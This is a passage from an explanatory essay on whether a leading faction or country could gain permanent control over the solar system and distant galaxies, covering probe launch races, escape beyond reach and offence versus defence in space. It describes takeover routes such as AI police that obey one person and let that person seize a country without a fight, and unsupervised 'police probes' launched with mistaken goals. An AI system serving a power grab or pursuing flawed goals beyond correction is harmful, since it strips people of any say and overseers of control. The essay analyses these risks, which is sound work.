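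If the winner is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from leaving. This is the strongest of the four replies, because governments already control borders and trade. But a rebel faction that could seize the government wouldn't need to outgrow the rest of the country, and a dominant country's government would be far more valuable to seize than any government today. Its AI police could prevent a coup from below, but if they obeyed one person, that person could take control of the whole country without a fight.

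The splits would also need room for growth. In the earlier model with n equal to 2, a group with 51 per cent of output would have to grow about 200-fold before it had 90 per cent. The faction that started with 26 per cent would then have to grow another 200-fold to do the same to the faction that started with 25. If the economy reached its physical limits after the first split, a second group couldn't break away through growth, though it could still use force.

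### Leaving the solar system

A leader that stayed united could still lose most of the universe, even if it kept most of the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long their Dyson swarm would take to launch probes to every galaxy within reach, where each probe would build its own industry.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machines | Launch time, 500-tonne machines |
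|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

The short times require a machine weighing as much as a few coins that could build factories from an asteroid, which is far beyond present engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If there were ten times as much large dust between galaxies, it would be difficult to reach beyond the nearest ones.

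If machines that small are possible, an owner of 1 per cent of the swarm could collect enough energy for the fusion launch in 25 days. To secure the galaxies, a leader who owned the other 99 per cent of the Sun's energy would still have to reach them first or stop everyone else from launching.

### Why the first to leave might not arrive first

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, shows when it is worth waiting for a faster ship. If the first ship travels at speed v₁ and the second leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂, the second arrives first at any distance L for which

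L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

A ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light with a one-year head start would reach the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, about seven months before a ship travelling at 99%. The faster ship would overtake it after 9.9 light-years and reach the centre of the Milky Way about 2,600 years earlier. Over a billion light-years, a ship that was faster by one part in a billion would make up a one-year delay.

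A head start matters much more inside the solar system, where machines build more machines, than it does for ships travelling beyond it. A ship in flight doesn't multiply, so a one-year head start stays at one year however far the ship travels.

A group with more resources could launch faster probes. If a group could turn matter entirely into energy, and made a fraction f of its matter into probes and used the rest to launch them, the probes would travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. If the probes took up half the group's matter, they would travel at 87 per cent of light speed. For a group with twice as much matter, the same probes would take up only a quarter of it, so they would travel at 97 per cent of light speed and reach a star 100 light-years away 12 years earlier.

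Sandberg concludes that between groups with equally mature technology, the richer one wins unless the poorer one surprises it. In his example, one group has 80 per cent of the solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a target 200 light-years away, where they arrive after 240 years. The other group lacks the resources to launch probes that fast, so it settles nearby stars first, uses their resources to launch faster probes, and reaches the target in 214 years. The richer group could have done the same, so it loses through bad strategy. A poorer group might also concentrate on a few targets or launch in secret.

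Some groups might only want to get away. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a group that left early and fast enough could settle where no one could ever follow. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) argue that the most likely options for competing groups are to flee in this way or to expand en masse to claim resources. A leader could prevent escapes by sending "police probes" almost everywhere. The probes would do nothing until someone else tried to build.

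Those probes would have to keep serving their makers' goals without supervision. Robin Hanson has argued that settlers who moved from star to star would evolve to expand ever faster, because the fastest would claim the most. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that direct launches would need only about two generations of probes to reach every star, which leaves little opportunity for evolution. The probes could also be launched with a mistake in their goals. A radio message could overtake them and correct it, but only if someone noticed the mistake in time, because the expansion of the universe will eventually put the most distant galaxies beyond the reach of any signal.

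### Could anyone hold a distant star?

Arriving first helps little if the next arrival can take over. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a probe would need about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use. A ship that arrived seven months before its rival would barely have started building when the rival appeared. Once the first ship had built an industry, its chance of keeping the system would depend on whether defence is easier than attack.

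Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay that treats an invader's need to slow down as a fundamental weakness, because the ship must carry its own braking fuel. By Sandberg's formula, a ship travelling at 87 per cent of light speed would need to start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload if it had a perfect engine, and more than 60,000 times if it had a fusion engine. The defender can use everything in its own system and can threaten to destroy those resources before the invader gets them, which would make the invasion a net loss.

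An attacker that only wanted to destroy could ignore both problems. Missiles don't have to slow down, and a laser beam gives no warning, since the first light to arrive is the attack itself. But 80,000 Hours points out that a laser beam can't change course after firing. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could still hit a star, but it would miss a space habitat that had changed its orbit even slightly.

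Distances between neighbouring stars are much shorter, and a huge solar collector may be too flimsy to dodge an attack. If owners had to replace their best collectors with smaller, sturdier ones, they would lose energy even if nobody attacked. Near Earth, attack may already be easier than defence. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more manoeuvrable spacecraft and better tracking of objects all favour the attacker.

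Defence therefore seems more likely to win between galaxies than around the Sun, where the contest would begin. But this is a guess about weapons nobody has built. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* warns that its author isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

### Control of everything, or most of everything?

If defence is much easier than attack, whoever first settles a star can keep it. MacAskill notes that the first division of the stars could then last indefinitely, apart from gifts and trade. A leader that claimed 99 per cent of them would have a permanent majority, but it wouldn't be a singleton, because it couldn't conquer the owners of the remaining 1 per cent. If attack is easier, the leader could take the rest, but it might also lose everything if it split into rival factions.

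To keep a majority, the leader needs enough of a limited resource, secure possession of it, and successors who don't give it away. Controlling the world permanently also requires the leader to stop everyone else from building dangerous weapons or leaving for places it doesn't govern, and to keep doing so through every change of leadership.

A permanent majority needn't make anyone poor, since even 1 per cent of the Sun's output would give each of eight billion people about 24 times as much energy as the whole world uses today. If defence were easy, these people would be safe as well as rich, but they would still have no say in how the leader used the other 99 per cent. MacAskill is mainly concerned with how good the future is as a whole, and by that standard a peaceful leader with 99 per cent of the stars would matter almost as much as a conqueror.
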